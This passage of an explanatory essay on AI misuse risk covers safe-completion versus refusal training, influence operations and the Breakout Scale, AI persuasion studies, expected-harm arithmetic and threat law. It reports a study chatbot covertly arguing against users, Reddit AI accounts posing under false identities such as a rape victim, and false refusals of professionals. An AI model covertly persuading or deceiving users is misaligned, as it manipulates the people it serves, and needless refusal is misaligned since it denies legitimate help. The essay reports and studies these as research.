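In the controlled comparison, the new training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. This comparison is weaker evidence about the training's effect because GPT-5 was also a newer and stronger model in other ways.

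Another test used 620 biology prompts, most of which could produce dangerous answers if a model replied in full detail. In the controlled comparison, the new method was as safe as refusal training and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Graders also assessed how serious the unsafe replies were, and found that 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

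Human reviewers broadly agreed when they compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without knowing which model had written them or what OpenAI's policy was. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

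The scoring method explains part of the gains in helpfulness. A bare refusal automatically received the lowest mark, while a refusal with safety advice received a higher one, whether or not the user wanted the advice. The human reviewers' preferences are better evidence that the change was an improvement, although the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves.

In the controlled comparison, the method did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. It also still considers intent, so if a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give someone else. This seems sensible, but it means attackers can get more help by hiding their intent.

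A licensed fireworks technician gets only general principles. Safe completions reduce false refusals but don't eliminate them, and a professional who needs the details may need verified access. Judging each reply separately can also miss help that builds up over many individually harmless answers or comes from several companies' models.

None of these tests measured uplift, because the graders judged how dangerous a reply looked and nobody tried to use it. A trial could randomly assign novices to a refusal-trained model or a safe-completion model and give both groups the same harmless stand-in task. If both groups did equally well, the extra helpfulness would have added little risk. If the safe-completion group did better, the general information in that model's replies would have been more useful than the graders assumed.

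*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of later work that also focuses on outputs, although its own method keeps the distinction between answering and refusing and tries to make refusals more constructive. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its October 2026 rule on past mass attacks, which limits detail whatever the user's reason for asking.

### Visible effort and measured reach

Covert influence operations, in which people try to change public opinion while hiding who they are, raise the same measurement problem. Investigators can count fake accounts and posts, but these counts measure the operators' effort, not whether anyone changed their mind.

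OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

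Despite this effort, the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, and their posts typically received few views. The operation's Telegram channels had more followers, about 10,000 to 20,000 each, but those counts do not show how many followers were real people or how many believed what they read.

OpenAI rated the operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo developed in 2020 to compare operations by how far their material spreads. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories:

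| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

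OpenAI placed the Russian operation at the lower end of Category Three. An earlier operation called Stop News showed the same gap between effort and reach. OpenAI (2025) reported that the operation had begun making more short videos and using several AI tools, but the main X account for its African campaign had only 172 followers.

The scale is practical because investigators can apply it quickly, using public evidence. But as Brookings acknowledges, it doesn't measure any change in the audience's behaviour. A fake that newspapers repeat to mock it could reach Category Four without persuading anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others. A forged document that misleads one minister might matter more than a post with a million views.

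Category Six also mixes evidence of effect with evidence of intent. It includes operations that provoke a new law and operations that call for violence, even if hardly anyone saw the call. Investigators have good reason to treat calls for violence as urgent, but including them means the rating no longer indicates how far the material spread.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be measured rigorously only as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. Uplift is measured with the same kind of comparison, but for an AI model instead of an influence operation. To estimate what AI added to an operation, an investigator would also need to compare the operation with the same one carried out without AI.

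In the Russian case, AI probably added little to the operation's reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts and to hide signs that they were Russian, while the website's articles came from elsewhere. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that the groups the company caught were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. But OpenAI can describe only the users it caught, who may be less skilled than those it missed. It also warns that the operators could have put the institute's website and false reputation to wider use later.

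### Covert and open persuasion

If a message does reach someone, an experiment can measure its effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

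Much of AI's persuasive effect fades over time. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that conversations with AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. When they contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI also did better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

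Those participants had agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic danger in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

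Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Users may have talked about the policy too rarely for the hidden arguments to have much effect. A covert persuader would face the same difficulty in real life, so this would not be a flaw in the experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

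The 21-point shift may not last either. If it faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 points would remain after a few months.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the modest effects of AI persuasion outside the lab than to its success in experiments. But Linch describes one live test with a stronger result. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts appeared to change minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. Some used false identities, including that of a rape victim. Most researchers rightly refuse to run such experiments, so published trials may underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve.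 However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, which made them a far more willing audience than most.

Those who control a popular chatbot are best placed to persuade people covertly, because an outside propagandist first has to find an audience. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would amount to a million people, enough to decide a close vote if the effect lasted. An average effect that looks harmless for one user can therefore matter when somebody can reach a very large number of users.

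## How should signs of intent and evidence of capacity be combined?

Expected harm puts a tiny effect on many people and a grave danger to one person on the same scale:

Expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it succeeds

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) recommended much the same calculation to the US Department of Homeland Security, which had to divide security funding among cities. Unlike Singer's Cold War formula, expected harm uses probabilities and includes the damage an attack would do.

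### Three people compared

The numbers in this table are invented and cover one year.

| Person | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man posts that he will blow up a stadium. He has no explosives and no idea how to make any. | 5% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.0005 |
| A microbiologist works with dangerous organisms and has threatened nobody. | 1 in a million | 20% | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
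| A man is furious with his brother, has said he will shoot him, and owns a pistol. | 2% | 50% | 1 | 0.01 |

The man with the pistol comes out 20 times as dangerous as the man who threatened the stadium, although he is less likely to try anything and could kill far fewer people. The microbiologist comes last, but a country with 100,000 such microbiologists would face 20 expected deaths a year from them, as many as from 2,000 men like the one with the pistol. Investigating each microbiologist would not work, because nothing distinguishes the one who might attack. Locked stores and a rule against working alone would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to guess who means harm.

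Each row covers only one kind of attack. RAND similarly defines a threat as the chance that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a particular period. The man who can't build a bomb could still stab somebody, but a stabbing would need its own row.

### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the chance of an attempt, the chance of success and the harm done is risky when different people estimate each factor, because capacity affects all three. Someone who owns a gun may be more likely to try a shooting, more likely to succeed and able to hurt more people. If an analyst raises the chance of an attempt because of the gun, the estimated chance of success must apply to people who would try, not to people in general.

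Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that attackers also choose when to attack. Suppose a man's chance of success is 10% on most days but 80% on one day in thirty, when his target is alone. His average chance is about 12%, but if he is patient enough to wait for the right day, the relevant figure is 80%.

A person who intends harm may also change his plan. In a hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A defender who calculates risk from these odds alone will guard only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will switch to A 40% of the time. Guarding against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between the two saves 576,000. Closing a case once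 a man's gun has been taken away is the same mistake, because he may switch to another plan.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise score, but weaker reasons to abandon the calculation. It still shows that a loud threat from someone who has no means to carry it out can matter less than a quieter threat from someone with a pistol.

### Adding evidence of means to the million accounts

In the example of the company with a million accounts, human review left about 8 dangerous accounts and 20 harmless ones, a precision of 29%. Suppose investigators then look for evidence of means, such as a gun registered at the person's address, and find it in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones.

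| | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human review | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |
| Evidence of means | about 6.5 | about 4 | 62% |
| No evidence of means | about 1.6 | about 16 | 9% |

If the company acts only where there is evidence of means, its precision more than doubles, but it drops a fifth of the dangerous accounts that had survived review, which lowers the recall of the whole process from 81% to 65%. The example counts people as dangerous only if they could carry out an attack, so the dangerous accounts it drops belong to people whose means the investigators failed to find.

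Dismissing the people in the last row would also be unwise. About one in eleven accounts with an upheld flag and no evidence of means is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 before any screening.

The 62% figure assumes independence. Among dangerous people, those whose flags survived review must be as likely as the rest to show evidence of means, and the same must hold among harmless people. The assumption fails if reviewers kept certain flags because the users wrote about guns, since a gun would then count once in the review and again as evidence of means. In that case, investigators might find evidence of means in 90% of the dangerous cases and 60% of the harmless ones, and precision would rise only to 38%.

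The error can also go the other way. If most of the false flags come from teenagers and novelists with no weapons, investigators might find the means to do harm in only 5% of the harmless cases, and precision would reach 87%. A company can't tell which situation it is in without following up a sample of cases, including some where investigators found no means.

### When evidence of means helps little

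Evidence of means helps distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones only if the means are uncommon. Almost every home has a kitchen knife. If investigators found one in all of the dangerous cases and 99% of the harmless ones, precision would stay at 29%. When someone threatens to stab a relative, investigators can learn more by asking about access and opportunity, such as whether the two live together and whether anyone else is at home.

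A person who wants to do harm strongly enough may acquire the means he lacks. Suppose a man has no gun today and a 10% chance of getting one in any month. The chance that he has one after eight months is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), so a search that found no gun in June would be weak evidence that he has none in February. Investigators should therefore ask how long it would take him to get what he lacks. Buying a legal rifle may take days, while learning to culture a virus could take years, so evidence that someone lacks the means stays reliable for longer when the means are hard to get.

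AI can weaken evidence of capacity by giving everyone the same skills. If a chatbot can program for any user, it matters less whether a suspect can program. AI also raises the total expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected harm from cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. If AI raised each factor by half, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴).

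Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of attack. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of these models, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which is sensible, especially as the language models often predicted smaller effects than the humans did.

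Where AI makes a skill common, the useful evidence of capacity becomes access to things an attacker may still need and a chatbot can't provide, such as a controlled material, a password or a way into a building.

### The burden on skilled people and lawful owners

Critics could fairly object that this approach treats people as suspects for owning a legal gun or knowing chemistry. How strong this objection is depends on which step comes first. In the example, the four harmless people with evidence of means were already among the 20 false flags, so checking for means added nobody to the list. If the company had checked for means first, it would have listed about 200,000 harmless people.

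Even in the better order, the burden is unequal, because checking for means clears the other 16 harmless people and leaves only gun owners and experts on the list. Police who expect a gun may also arrive with their own weapons drawn, which makes a mistake more dangerous for the person they visit. A chatbot company with access to gun registers and employment histories would threaten everyone's privacy, so it is better to leave those checks to authorities that already have lawful access, and to make them only after a serious sign of intent.

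The best reply to the objection is that capacity should determine the response to a threat but never count as proof of guilt. If a farmer threatens a neighbour, the shotgun he has owned for twenty years is a reason to visit him sooner, but it isn't evidence that he meant the threat.

A recent change in capacity can be evidence of intent, though. If the farmer bought the shotgun the day after the threat, the purchase may be a step in a plan. Investigators should record the weapon, the date it was acquired and the apparent reason.

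### What the criminal law asks about capacity

Criminal law often punishes people for attempting crimes they could not have completed. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) gives American examples. Courts have upheld attempt convictions when a pickpocket reached into an empty pocket, when a gunman fired into a bed where his intended victim usually slept, and when someone pulled the trigger of an unloaded gun.

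The textbook section *Punishing Attempts* gives two reasons for punishing people who try to commit a crime and fail. They are likely to remain dangerous, and without laws against attempts the police would have no authority to stop a crime before it is completed. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket still has the skill to steal from the next one. The law disregards this kind of incapacity because it is temporary.

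Courts are much less willing to convict somebody who tries to kill by witchcraft. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission gives two reasons for this exception, which lawyers call inherent impossibility. The conduct isn't dangerous enough to be a crime, and absurd means make it hard to know whether the person wanted the victim dead. Capacity can therefore be evidence of intent, since people who are serious about killing usually choose methods that might work. The inference is far from certain, because someone who sincerely believes in curses may turn to a knife when the curse fails.

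Under the commission's draft, someone would be guilty of an attempt if they were "dangerously close" to committing the crime, or would have been if the facts were as they believed. In the second case, the conduct must also be "reasonably adapted" to the crime. Under an instruction published by New Jersey Courts, jurors are to consider the facts as a *reasonable* person would have believed them to be, which also seems to exclude the witch. Both tests require conduct, so a man who has only written about robbing a bank is not guilty of an attempt, though an armed robber whom police stop a few blocks from the bank may be.

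Assault law often depends on what the victim could see. In many American states, a man who points an unloaded gun at a stranger commits assault if the stranger reasonably fears being shot, because apparent ability to injure is enough. California's penal code is stricter and requires a "present ability" to injure. States that accept apparent ability protect people from fear as well as injury, and the victim's fear is the same whether or not the gun is loaded.

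In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may ban "true threats", meaning serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people. The speaker "need not actually intend to carry out the threat", because the ban also protects people from fear and the disruption it causes. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that the speaker planned the violence or had the means to commit it.

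Billy Counterman received four and a half years in prison for stalking after he sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that test by seven votes to two and sent the case back to Colorado, according to Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. The state must prove that the defendant had some understanding that his statements were threatening, and recklessness is enough, according to Willamette Law Online's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) explains that a speaker is reckless if he knows that others could take his words as a threat of violence and delivers them anyway.

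This rule fits messages to a victim better than messages to a chatbot. Counterman was writing to the woman he frightened. A person who treats a chatbot as a diary, as the woman in Bonita Springs reportedly did, may not expect anyone to read the words, let alone the target. Her message could still be good evidence of danger, but whether it is a crime depends on the state's law and on what she understood.

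A company that reports a user should therefore say whether it is reporting a message that may be an illegal threat or predicting that the user may be about to shoot someone. The first claim doesn't require evidence of a gun, but evidence of capacity matters a great deal to the second. Both fall far short of a conviction, for which prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Even in the group with evidence of means, precision was 62%, so nearly four people in ten were harmless.

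### Matching the response to the evidence

One way to choose a response is to count the harmless people who would receive it for each dangerous one. These are the figures for the million accounts:

| What is known | Harmless people per dangerous person | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond having an account | 100,000 | Limit the most dangerous details in answers to everyone |
| The detector flagged the account | about 110 | Have a person review the conversation |
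| Reviewers upheld the flag, and nobody has checked for means | about 2.5 | Ban the account if it broke the rules, and refer a credible threat to someone who can check |
| Somebody checked and found no means | about 10 | Make a welfare contact, and check again later |
| Somebody checked and found means | about 0.6 | Have the police act urgently and warn the target |

A response is worth using if the harm it prevents in each dangerous case exceeds the harm it does to each harmless person multiplied by the number in the middle column. A limited answer passes this test easily when the omitted detail would help an attacker and few other people need it. An armed visit to everyone the detector flagged would fail badly, because about 110 innocent people would have guns pointed at them for each dangerous person.

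The third and fourth rows differ in whether anyone has looked for evidence of capacity. Only a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of danger from 29% to 9%. A chatbot company can rarely do such a search, so it should write "unknown" in the referral and leave the police to find out. If the user mentioned a gun, the company should say that the claim comes from the user.

A ban is appropriate for someone who keeps breaking the rules, whatever their capacity to do harm. But as the Tumbler Ridge case showed, a ban does not remove a gun from the house, so a company that bans someone over violence should decide at the same time whether anyone else needs to know.

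A welfare contact is a conversation meant to find out what is wrong and offer help. A parent or school counsellor might have it with a teenager, and a mental health worker or unarmed local officer with an adult. It suits the fourth group because a 9% chance of serious violence is too high to ignore, but any response would also burden ten harmless people for each dangerous one. If the person making the contact learns that the danger is greater than it looked, they can ask for a faster response.

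Other responses make the target harder to harm. RAND compares a hotel with a fortified military base and notes that even if terrorists were equally likely to attack either with a car bomb, the hotel would be more likely to suffer serious damage. Similarly, a woman whose former partner has threatened her can change her locks, and her employer can stop telling callers when she finishes work. These steps reduce his access and opportunity whether or not he meant what he wrote, and they do not penalize him if he turns out to be harmless.
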